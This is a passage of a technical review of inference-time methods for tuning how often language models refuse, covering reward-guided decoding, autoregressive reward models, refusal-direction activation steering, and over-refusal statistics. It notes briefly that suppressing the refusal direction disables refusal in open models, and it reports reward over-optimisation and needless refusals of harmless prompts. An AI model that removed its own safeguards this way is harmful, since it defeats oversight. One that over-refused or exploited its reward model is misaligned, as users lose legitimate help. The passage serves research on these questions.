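This is not quite the best policy for whole replies, because V is calculated as if the frozen model will write the rest of the reply alone, when the scorer will guide those tokens too. The exact solution would multiply each token's probability by the average of exp(r/β), whereas controlled decoding uses exp of the average r/β. Suppose β = 1 and replies that begin with "Sure" have a reward of 2 half the time and −2 the other half. The average reward is 0, so controlled decoding multiplies the probability of "Sure" by 1. The exact solution multiplies it by (e² + e⁻²)/2, or about 3.8, because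 later guidance would favour the high-reward continuations. Controlled decoding therefore undervalues openings whose final reward varies widely. The reward for a plain refusal is more predictable, so this error probably makes a guided model refuse too often.

The block-by-block version samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there. K sets the guidance strength, since K = 1 leaves the frozen model unchanged and a larger K provides more continuations to choose from. If each block is a whole reply, this becomes best-of-K, which returns the highest-scoring of K replies. Shorter blocks can give similar results with a smaller K. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded long replies, block-by-block decoding with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-K with K = 50. Shorter blocks also let a user start reading before the whole reply is finished.

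However, the program can only choose among the responses it samples from the frozen model. If that model refuses a certain request 1% of the time, 16 samples will include a refusal in only about 15% of cases. In the rest, no harmlessness weight can produce a refusal. The token-by-token version avoids this limit because it can raise the probability of any token.

Mudgal and colleagues tested both versions on helpfulness and harmlessness using the smallest PaLM 2 model. Token-by-token control brought little improvement over the other methods. Block-by-block control helped substantially but did not match best-of-K. One likely reason is that the scorer picked the preferred reply from a pair of finished replies only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the full reward model and 50% for guessing.

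In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) could not improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct with controlled decoding. The average reward fell as they raised the guidance strength, which suggests that the scorer's predictions were poor. But Mudgal and colleagues found that a scorer trained for one PaLM 2 model worked well on another, so an operator may not need a new scorer for every model update.

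### Weighting two scorers

With one scorer for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, the program uses a weighted sum:

V = (1 − w) · V_help + w · V_harm

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so this is exactly the value of the blended reward. If both scorers are accurate, combining them adds no error. The block-by-block version picks the block with the highest weighted sum.

Suppose a frozen model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.2, "Sure" 0.6 and "It" 0.2. Their helpfulness values are 0, 2 and 1, and their harmlessness values are 2, −1 and 1. With β = 1 and a harmlessness weight of 0.5, the weighted values are 1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(weighted value) gives 0.544, 0.989 and 0.544, and dividing by their total of 2.077 gives the second row of this table:

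| Harmlessness weight | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Even with all the weight on harmlessness, the probability of "Sorry" reaches only 66%, because the frozen model's own preference for "Sure" still affects the result. Doubling the guidance strength at a weight of 0.9 raises that probability from 59% to 82%. An operator has to set both the weight and the strength, and a weight that works well at one strength may cause too many refusals at another.

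Mudgal and colleagues combined two scorers, one covering both helpfulness and harmlessness and the other covering length. Guidance from the first scorer alone made replies longer. Giving length a negative weight returned them to normal length but reduced quality somewhat. The experiment shows that an operator can rebalance two rewards without retraining. It did not trade helpfulness against harmlessness or test control over how readily the model refuses.

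### Reward models that score every token

Xu and colleagues' GenARM removes the need to predict how a reply will end. Its reward model is itself a language model, and the reward for a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1})

The team calls this an autoregressive reward model (ARM). They train it on the same pairs of finished replies as a standard reward model, so that the preferred reply's token scores add up to a higher total. One pass through the ARM then scores every possible next token.

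This fixes the problem that Rashid and colleagues identified. An ARM's token probabilities must add up to one at every step, so the scores of all finished replies determine the score of each token. The constraint does not limit which preferences the model can express. Xu and colleagues prove that subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt turns any reward into a log-probability, and this changes neither the ranking of replies nor the optimal policy.

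The program multiplies the frozen model's probabilities by those of the ARMs, one for each objective:

p(z) ∝ π_frozen(z) · π_help(z)^(w_help/β) · π_harm(z)^(w_harm/β)

This is a weighted product like those in multi-objective decoding, and it has the same error from normalising at each token. Unlike in multi-objective decoding, the large model needs no training. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter ARM guiding a 70-billion-parameter model recovered more than 70% of the improvement that the large model gained from preference training. When the ARM and the guided model each had 7 billion parameters, GenARM generated 128 tokens in 7.28 seconds, slightly faster than ARGS. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's replies in 48% of comparisons with a preference-trained model, and preferred the trained model's replies in 45%.

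Xu and colleagues also tested a request for help posting a tweet that would look as if it came from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness explained how to do it, and one trained only for harmlessness rejected the idea. GenARM, with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account. A good refusal dial should produce this kind of partial answer, though this is a single example.

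*PARM* (Lin, Jiang et al., 2025) points out two weaknesses in GenARM. It needs a separate ARM for each objective and must run all of them for every token. The ARMs are also trained separately, so blending their scores 50:50 is not guaranteed to balance the objectives 50:50 in the replies.

PARM replaces the separate ARMs with a single one that takes the preference weights as an input. The difficulty is to make a few weights control a model with billions of parameters. A low-rank adapter normally changes a large weight matrix θ by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. PARM places a small square matrix W between them:

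θ(w) = θ + s · B · W(w) · A

Here, s is a fixed scale, and a single linear layer computes the entries of W from the preference weights w. Lin and colleagues call the adapter bilinear. At rank 4, an ordinary adapter adds up four basic matrices, each made from one column of B and the matching row of A. With W, the adapter combines every column with every row, giving 16 basic matrices, each with its own coefficient. A second part of the adapter does not depend on the preference weights and learns what the objectives have in common.

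At each training step, the program draws random preference weights and builds the adapter for them. It then measures the loss on each objective's data and updates the adapter to reduce the weighted sum of the losses. Training therefore covers the blends that operators will later request, which addresses the mismatch in GenARM.

Lin and colleagues show how PARM answered a request for help with insurance fraud. With all the weight on helpfulness, it complied, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused and suggested legal ways to save money. At equal weights, the reply was confused rather than cautious, starting as advice on not getting caught but going on to recommend filing accurate claims and consulting a lawyer.

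Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM's adapter still tangles the objectives together, because its two parts extract features from the text separately and neither cleanly isolates what it should. UniARM extracts one set of features, h, and uses the preference weights only to rescale and shift them:

h_new = (1 + γ) ⊙ h + η

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. UniARM takes a vector representing a written description of each objective, averages these vectors using the preference weights, and passes the average through a small network to get γ and η. Changing the preference weights therefore changes how much each feature counts, but not which features the ARM extracts. Xie and colleagues also add a training loss based on which reply is better overall at the chosen preference weights. Once an operator has chosen these weights, the program can fold the rescaling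 into the ARM's parameters, so it adds no time per token.

Xie and colleagues measured the running costs with three objectives, using ARMs with 7 billion parameters to guide a model with 13 billion:

| Method | ARMs run for each token | Trained parameters | Time for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 3 | 18.87 million | 18.61 s |
| PARM | 1 | 6.29 million | 8.69 s |
| UniARM | 1 | 6.29 million | 8.69 s |

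The number of trained parameters falls by two-thirds, but the time falls by only about half because the frozen model still has to run. The saving also depends on the size of the ARM. When Lin and colleagues used ARMs with 1.1 billion parameters to guide a 7-billion-parameter model, GenARM took 48.39 seconds for 512 tokens and PARM took 38.96. UniARM requires the same resources as PARM, so the reason to prefer it would be better control, and Xie and colleagues do report a larger hypervolume for it.

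### Choosing the weights against the worst case

All these methods need someone to choose the weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, have the program choose them instead. Their method, RMOD, treats decoding as a game between two players. One player picks the weights that make the current policy look worst, and the other picks the policy that does best against those weights:

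max over π, min over w, of Σ_g w_g · V_g(π)/β − KL(π ‖ π_frozen)

V_g(π) is the expected value for objective g. For any fixed weights, the best policy is the one from controlled decoding. Substituting it into the game leaves a problem in the weights alone:

w* = the weights that minimise log Σ_z π_frozen(z) · exp(Σ_g w_g · V_g(z)/β)

The problem is convex, so a simple descent method will find the minimum. At the solution, every objective with nonzero weight has the same expected value.

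In the example with "Sorry", "Sure" and "It", the solution is a harmlessness weight of about 0.70. At that weight, "Sorry" has a probability of 43%, and the expected helpfulness and harmlessness are both 0.86. Any other weight would lower one of them.

This balance depends on the absolute level of each reward model's scores, which preference training leaves undefined. A reward model learns only the differences between replies' scores, and adding 1 to every score leaves those differences unchanged. The added constant cancels out in ordinary guided decoding, but in RMOD it makes harmlessness appear better satisfied. In the example, adding 1 to every harmlessness value lowers the weight on harmlessness from 0.70 to 0.48 and the probability of "Sorry" from 43% to 25%. An operator would therefore need to calibrate the rewards against each other for the worst case to be meaningful.

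RMOD samples 16 blocks of 16 tokens, adjusts the weights, and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. Son and colleagues tested it with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reply won if the lower of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores beat the lower of the unguided model's two scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD won 59.1% of the time and equal weights won 57.6%, a gap that could be chance on a test of about a thousand prompts. The benefit was clearer on a dataset with five objectives, where equal weights improved the other four at the expense of safety and RMOD avoided that trade-off.

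Choosing the weights adds less than 4.5% to controlled decoding time, but decoding block by block is slow. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as the Gemma model alone. RMOD also chooses the preference weights itself, so the operator can't set them. The operator can still set 1/β, where a higher value concentrates the weight on the worst objective and a lower one spreads it more evenly. RMOD could protect a minimum level of harmlessness, but it gives a clinician no direct way to ask for fewer refusals.

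### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model only approximates what people want, and strong guidance pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores too highly. The result is over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the replies get worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the gap between measured and true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

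Wang and colleagues measured this by guiding Qwen3-8B with ARGS at guidance strengths from 0.5 to 2. The average reward rose with the strength, but at the higher strengths, GPT-4 rated the guided reply as equal to or better than the unguided one less than 40% of the time.

Best-of-K sampling has the same problem. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), as the number of candidates increased, the reward kept rising, but the accuracy of the chosen answers on a test of general knowledge and reasoning rose and then fell. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which such a decline is inevitable and offers a way to find how strongly to optimize for the reward before stopping.

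When Wang and colleagues capped the reward for each token at 2, the decline disappeared even at high guidance strengths. They prove that the cap divided by β limits how far the guided model can drift from the frozen one. But a cap gives adequate and excellent replies the same score. Their alternative gives nearly the full reward to replies above a threshold and almost none to those below it, with a separate threshold for each prompt. GPT-4 rated the resulting replies as equal to or better than those from uncapped guidance in about 67% of comparisons.

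*Swiss-Knife* (2026) compares candidates in pairs instead of always taking the one with the highest score. This limits the damage from a wrongly inflated score, which could otherwise decide the outcome. Pairwise comparison reduced judged toxicity by 47% relative to a method that always took the top-scoring candidate.

None of these tests measured refusal. If guidance is used to adjust how readily a model refuses, the obvious risk is that evasive replies score higher for harmlessness, as Bai and colleagues found with their early assistants. Strong guidance towards harmlessness could then produce more evasive replies, even to harmless prompts, without teaching an operator anything about danger.

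Reward models can also go wrong because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Models trained on both often did worse on each objective than models trained on that objective alone. On one set of dangerous requests, the harmlessness models scored the refusal higher 96% of the time, and the mixed models only 42%.

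The results on XSTest's look-alike safe and unsafe prompts put this in a different light:

| Training data | Prefers refusal on unsafe prompts | Prefers an answer on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

The single-objective models score well on one column by favouring refusals, or answers, almost regardless of the prompt. Averaged over the two columns, each gets about 52%, close to guessing, while the mixed models get 75%. Only the mixed models have learnt much about telling the prompts apart, which is necessary for adjusting refusals selectively. Blending the scores of two single-objective models could mostly only shift the boundary between answering and refusing.

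Tanwar and Atanasova traced the conflict to individual neurons, the units that make up a model's layers. They identified the 10% of neurons most active for each objective and found that the two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2.

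They then copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the mixed model. On harmlessness tasks, activations from the two models usually moved the mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions, which suggests that the objectives compete for the same neurons. There was little sign of this on helpfulness tasks. All the models came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Bai and colleagues found that the conflict between objectives affected larger preference models less, so the effect may be weaker in an ARM with 7 billion parameters.

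PARM and UniARM also train one model on both objectives, but they avoid part of this problem because the model receives the preference weights. It can rank an answer above a refusal at one setting of the weights and below it at another, whereas a mixed reward model applies the same ranking for every user.

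## Scaling a refusal direction inside the model

Activation steering adds a stored vector, multiplied by the steering coefficient α, to the activations at one layer. This takes almost no extra time or memory, whereas mixing predictions and guiding with reward models both usually require running at least one extra model for every token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) introduced the standard way of finding a vector that controls refusal.

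### Estimating the direction

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They ran each one through a chat model and recorded the activations at the last few tokens before the reply, where the model has read the whole request but written nothing. At each layer and token position, they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

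r = (average h for harmful prompts) − (average h for harmless prompts)

This is the difference-in-means vector. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts and leaves what separates the two sets. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate vector. The team used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

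Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with harmful prompts averaging (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). Then r is (4, 0). A harmless prompt at (1.5, 3) moves to (3.5, 3) at α = 0.5 and to (5.5, 3) at α = 1, while its second number, which might encode the topic, stays the same. At α = 1, the average harmless prompt moves to (5, 2), the original average for harmful prompts.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models rarely refused harmless instructions until the researchers added the refusal direction at one layer, for every token. Google's Gemma 7B then refused to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The researchers also found that suppressing the direction disables refusal in open models.

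The yoga reply points to an ambiguity in the method. Unlike the harmless prompts, the harmful ones are dangerous and make the model refuse, so the vector could represent either danger or refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may represent "harm" or "danger", and they call it the "refusal direction" only because of its effect on the model.

### One vector moves the threshold for every prompt

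Suppose the model gives each prompt a score, equal to how far its activation extends along the refusal direction, and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold t. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length one, the score is r̂ · h. Steering changes it to

r̂ · (h + α·r̂) = r̂ · h + α

Every score rises by α, whether or not the prompt is harmful. The model now refuses whenever r̂ · h > t − α, as if the operator had lowered the threshold by α instead of changing the activations. The operator chose the vector before the prompt arrived, so the vector carries no information about whether that prompt is harmful.

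Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.5.

| α | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 7% | 62 points |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
| 1.5 | 98% | 50% | 48 points |
| 3 | 100% | 93% | 7 points |

The model first starts refusing the harmless prompts with the highest scores, which most resemble harmful prompts, so a security engineer would notice the change before someone asking for a recipe.

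Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates a judge's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the judge's readiness to say yes. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusal. The paper counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. If H and F are the rates of hits and false alarms, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, then

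d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two kinds of prompt. The criterion c is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily. In the table, d′ is 2 in every row, while c falls from 0.5 to −2.5. Changing only c can't make the model better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The paper finds that system prompts also act mostly on the threshold.

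Experiments on other decisions support this account of steering. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how language models decide whether a situation calls for action, such as using a software tool. Adding a vector to the activations moved the criterion. Training models to imitate their own steered copies also moved the criterion, without significantly changing sensitivity. With steering, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model called a tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, and its accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

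*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes a similar test on a model that grades damage to buildings from images. Steering it towards fear lowered the criterion by 1.515 and d′ by 0.493. An overall accuracy score still improved, because the unsteered model had been too reluctant to report severe damage. A better score after steering therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at telling cases apart, since steering may only have corrected a badly placed threshold.

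### How refusal and over-refusal rise with the dose

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) report the fullest measurements of refusal itself in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They collected eleven sets of prompts that a model should decline or push back on. Some sets contain requests for something harmful, such as hate speech or help with a crime. Others contain incomplete questions, requests that exceed the model's abilities, or questions that treat it as a person with a body. For each set, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones.

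The eleven vectors point in different directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes, but only 0.13 between a general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests. Typical pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6. New samples of prompts from the same category gave nearly identical vectors, with average cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain these differences.

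The team then steered Gemma along each direction at several strengths and measured refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. These are the results for two of the directions:

| α | General safety: harmful refused | General safety: harmless refused | Incomplete requests: harmful refused | Incomplete requests: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 94% | 20% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 92% | 38% |
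| 60 | 100% | 99% | 94% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts measures how selective the steering is at a given strength. A gap of 100 points would mean that the model refused every harmful prompt and no harmless ones, and a gap of zero means that it refused both equally often. For the general safety direction, the gap falls from 70 points at α = 10 to 38, then 1, then 0 as α increases. Raising α from 10 to 60 makes the model refuse 5 more of every 100 harmful prompts and 74 more of every 100 harmless ones.

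The gap is easy to read, but it depends on both the model's sensitivity and the position of its threshold. In the earlier example, it grew from 62 points to 68 and then shrank to 7, although the model's ability to tell the prompts apart never changed. Calculating d′ from Gemma's rates removes the threshold's effect. Between α = 10 and α = 30, d′ falls from about 2.3 to 1.7 for the general safety direction, and it also falls for all ten other directions. Each value is uncertain by about 0.3, and all eleven directions were tested on the same prompts, so the falls aren't independent evidence. Still, they suggest that strong steering makes the model worse at telling the prompts apart, as well as lowering its threshold. Beyond α = 60, both rates are close to 100% for most of the safety-related directions, which leaves too little variation to calculate a reliable d′.

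In Llama-3-8B, steering along the general safety direction was somewhat selective at low strength. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased refusals of harmful prompts from 44% to 58%, but refusals of harmless ones only from 26% to 31%. At α = 2.5, the selectivity was gone, and the model refused 99% of harmful prompts and 100% of harmless ones. The exact figures at low α are uncertain, because the accuracies the paper lists for those runs don't match those implied by the refusal rates.

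The starting point of the Gemma curves is also doubtful. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model should wrongly answer half of the harmful ones and wrongly refuse half of the harmless ones. Both curves should then start at 50%. But at α = 10, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of the harmless prompts. A vector that strengthens refusal is unlikely to have halved over-refusal, so the true starting rate was probably below 50%. The selection also makes the test prompts more difficult than everyday ones, so over-refusal on everyday prompts would be lower than these figures at the same α.

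The directions give nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. At α = 60, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for help with crimes gave 98% and 66% at half that strength (α = 30), although the cosine between the two directions is only 0.41. This comparison is more informative than the paper's main results, which use α = 100. At that strength, nearly every direction makes Gemma refuse nearly everything, so the rates would match even if the directions worked quite differently at lower strengths.

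The choice of direction does affect the reason the model gives for refusing. When Joad and colleagues used the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's replies cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for unqualified professional advice, all of them cited safety or ethics. The reasons were less distinct in Llama. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a similar pattern for refusals based on missing knowledge and those based on safety. The two have separate directions, and adding either one generally raised the refusal rate, most in Llama and least in Gemma.

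Joad and colleagues found a direction for over-refusal by comparing harmless prompts that a model had wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it had answered. This direction was almost perpendicular to the main refusal direction, with a cosine of about 0.10. Over-refusal may therefore have a partly separate cause, which an operator could adjust without moving the main refusal threshold. But the over-refusal direction varied more between samples, with an average cosine of 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the main direction.

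### One direction or many

Arditi and colleagues found one refusal direction, and Joad and colleagues found eleven. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that even five directions are too few for some refusals. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between their tests.

An addition test checks whether a vector is sufficient for refusal by adding it and seeing whether the model refuses harmless requests. A suppression test checks whether the vector is necessary by suppressing it and seeing whether the model still refuses. A vector can pass the first test and fail the second if the model has several mechanisms that can produce a refusal.

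Arditi and colleagues found that one direction passed both tests for safety refusals. Joad and colleagues' dose-response curves are addition tests. They show that many vectors are sufficient, which is compatible with any one of them being sufficient alone. Their suppression tests show the limits of the single-direction account. With the safety direction suppressed, Gemma refused almost no prompts in most of the harm-related categories, but it still refused 34% to 45% of prompts in the categories that have little to do with safety, such as incomplete requests.

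Wang, Miehling and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can both induce and suppress it reliably, with little gain from adding more. They tested one, two, three and five directions on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. A reply counted as a success only if it was also coherent.

They studied two kinds of refusal. For safety refusals, they contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and a single direction was enough for both the addition and suppression tests. For what they call refusal in general contexts, they instructed the model either to refuse or to answer harmless questions. Five directions were not enough for this kind of refusal. In Llama, the addition test stopped improving at about three directions with one of the methods, but suppression failed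 in every setting. In Qwen, suppression changed the model's refusals but also made many replies incoherent. Suppressing the safety direction had little effect on general refusals.

Across the studies, one direction controls safety refusals in the models tested, but it does not control every way of declining. The five-direction result is narrower than it may seem, because the model in that experiment refused when a prompt told it to refuse everything. A model can follow that prompt using the same mechanism it uses for any other instruction, so the result may be more about following instructions than about refusing.

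Another argument for many directions is weaker because it relies on how widely a steering vector's magnitude is spread across its entries, and a single direction can have thousands of nonzero entries. *Refusal Steering* (2025) makes this argument about a Qwen reasoning model with 80 billion parameters. The ten largest entries of the model's steering vector made up only 1.9% of the vector's total magnitude, which the paper interprets as a sign that refusal isn't concentrated in a single direction. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) provides better evidence. It found that the reasoning a model writes before its answer partly resists steering, so refusal in such models doesn't depend on one direction alone.

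For an operator who wants more refusals, the relevant test is whether adding a vector to the model's activations makes it refuse, and a single vector is enough to do this. Additional directions mainly let the operator choose how the refusal is worded.

### Which parts of the network carry the effect

The steered layer is usually near the middle of the network, and later layers turn the added vector into words. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced this process in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text and estimated how much each connection between the network's components contributed to the change in the next token. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, a random selection twice as large recovered less than 10% of it.

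These layers consist mainly of attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which process each token separately. One part of attention computes scores that determine which earlier tokens to read from, and the other determines what information to copy from them. To compare these parts, Cheng and colleagues steered each model to refuse harmless prompts while preventing the vector from affecting one part at a time. The table shows how many harmless prompts the models still answered, so a high figure means the blocked part was important for steering.

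| What the team blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Changes to which tokens attention reads | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Changes to what attention copies | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| The vector's direct input to the MLPs | 29% | 53% | 62% |

On average across this test and one that steered the models the opposite way, freezing the attention scores reduced the steering effect by only 8.83%. Freezing what attention copies reduced it by 64%, and blocking the direct input to the MLPs reduced it by about 45%.

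This fits the threshold account well. Steering changes what attention passes on but barely changes which parts of the request the model attends to, so it doesn't make the model examine the request more carefully. The vector's direct contribution through an attention head is also the same for every prompt, apart from a scaling factor. Cheng and colleagues translated these contributions into the words they make more likely. For one head in Gemma, these included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety".

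The mechanism also helps explain why distinct directions have such similar effects. Cheng and colleagues compared the difference-in-means vector with vectors from two training methods. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set found for one vector worked for the others. Each vector also kept most of its effect when the team set 85% to 96% of its entries to zero. Two vectors can therefore differ in most of their entries but be similar in the few that produce the effect. Joad and colleagues' findings are compatible with this. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into simpler features, and found a core of features that all eleven kinds of refusal share.

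### Choosing the layer and the strength

Researchers usually choose the layer by trial. Joad and colleagues read and steered activations at layer 20 in Gemma, 16 in Llama and 14 in Qwen. *Refusal Steering* chose layer 42 of its larger model, where a prompt's position along the vector correlated best with how confidently the model refused. The layer that works in one model therefore doesn't indicate which layer will work in another.

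The effect of a given α depends on the model and on the length of the vector it multiplies. Joad and colleagues scaled every direction to length one, and needed α = 100 to saturate refusal in Gemma, 15 in Qwen and 2.5 in Llama, because activations differ greatly in size between models. Arditi and colleagues kept the vector's original length, so α = 1 always covers the full distance between the average harmless and the average harmful prompt. This scale is more meaningful to an operator, although the same α can still produce different refusal rates in two models.

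An operator also needs a rule for when to stop increasing α. Joad and colleagues describe taking the smallest α that achieves at least 90% refusal on harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal below a chosen limit. By this rule, α = 10 would have been the natural setting for the general safety direction in Gemma. At that setting, Gemma refused 95% of harmful prompts and 25% of harmless ones. The main results use α = 100, which is useful for studying saturation but which no operator would deploy.

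A vector from one language works in others. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated prompts into 13 languages besides English and steered three models with vectors from English, German or Thai. In most languages, the share of harmful prompts that the models answered fell to nearly zero. The exception was Yoruba, in which Gemma answered 58% of harmful prompts before steering and still answered 28% with the English vector.

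The refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages, which explains the transfer. However, harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct groups outside English. Llama's separation score, where higher is better, was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. The reported results for adding a vector cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show how many harmless ones the models began to refuse. Under the threshold account, a model with poorer separation has to refuse more harmless prompts to refuse the same share of harmful ones. With a d′ of 2, refusing 98% of harmful prompts means refusing about 50% of harmless ones. With a d′ of 1, it means refusing about 84%. An operator who calibrates α only in English could therefore cause many more needless refusals in other languages.

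High values of α also damage the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified model in which the logits depend linearly on the steered activation. If one unit of the vector adds m_i to the logit of token i, the probabilities become

p_i(α) ∝ p_i(0) · exp(α · m_i)

This is the formula for reward-guided decoding, with m_i as a fixed reward for each token. The probability of a token rises with α as long as its m_i is above the average, weighted by the current probabilities. But the average also rises with α, because probability keeps moving to tokens with higher values. Most of the tokens that steering favours therefore become more likely at first and then less likely again. Suppose that "Sure", "I" and "Sorry" start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and that their values of m are 0, 2 and 3:

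| α | "Sure" | "I" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 86% |

Both "I" and "Sorry" can begin a sensible refusal, but as α increases, only the token with the highest m remains likely. The program adds the same vector at every step, so it favors the same few tokens whatever the previous words were, which probably leads to repetition. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a "sweet spot", a range of α in which the intended tokens dominate but the choice hasn't yet narrowed to a few of them. Experiments on eleven language models supported their predictions.

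The simplified model also leaves out the rescaling in real networks, where later layers bring the activation to a standard size before using it. If a prompt's activation has length 10 and the added vector has length 100 at right angles to it, the prompt's contribution after rescaling is only about a tenth of the standard size. This makes harmful and harmless prompts hard to distinguish, which may be why d′ fell in Gemma as α increased.

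Damaged text can also distort the measurement of refusal. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, compared a keyword test for refusal with an independent judge. The two agreed on only 60% of replies at α = 10 and 50% at α = 20, because the replies had collapsed into repetition with no refusal phrases. A keyword test would show refusal falling at high α when the model had become incoherent. Joad and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a trained classifier. On replies where the annotators were unanimous, it agreed with the human labels 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching.

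An operator can detect the damage earlier by tracking the length of the replies and how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used both measures while steering models towards honesty and compassion. With a fixed vector for compassion, replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once α reached 4. Two other methods, which adjust the steering strength, kept replies at or below their normal length.

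Even careful calibration gives a single α that is a compromise across prompts. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis, the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, so an α that is barely enough for one request can be too much for another. They suggest choosing α separately for each prompt, which would also make the steering depend in part on the request.

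## Making the steering depend on the request

A program can apply a plain refusal vector more selectively by checking each prompt and adding the vector only when the prompt looks harmful.

In the earlier threshold example, α = 3 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 69% to 100%, but it raised refusals of harmless ones from 7% to 93%. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, and the program steers only those. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model refuses 97% of harmful prompts and 11% of harmless ones. If the detector instead flags half of the harmless prompts, the model refuses 50% of harmless prompts. The detector makes the steering selective, and α determines how reliably the model refuses a flagged prompt.

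### Steering only on a match

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of this kind, called CAST, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. CAST uses a condition vector c, which represents a class of prompts, alongside the usual refusal vector v. To find a condition vector for harmful prompts, they generated 4,050 such prompts by machine across 45 categories and paired each with an ordinary instruction. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and used the direction along which these averages varied most as the condition vector.

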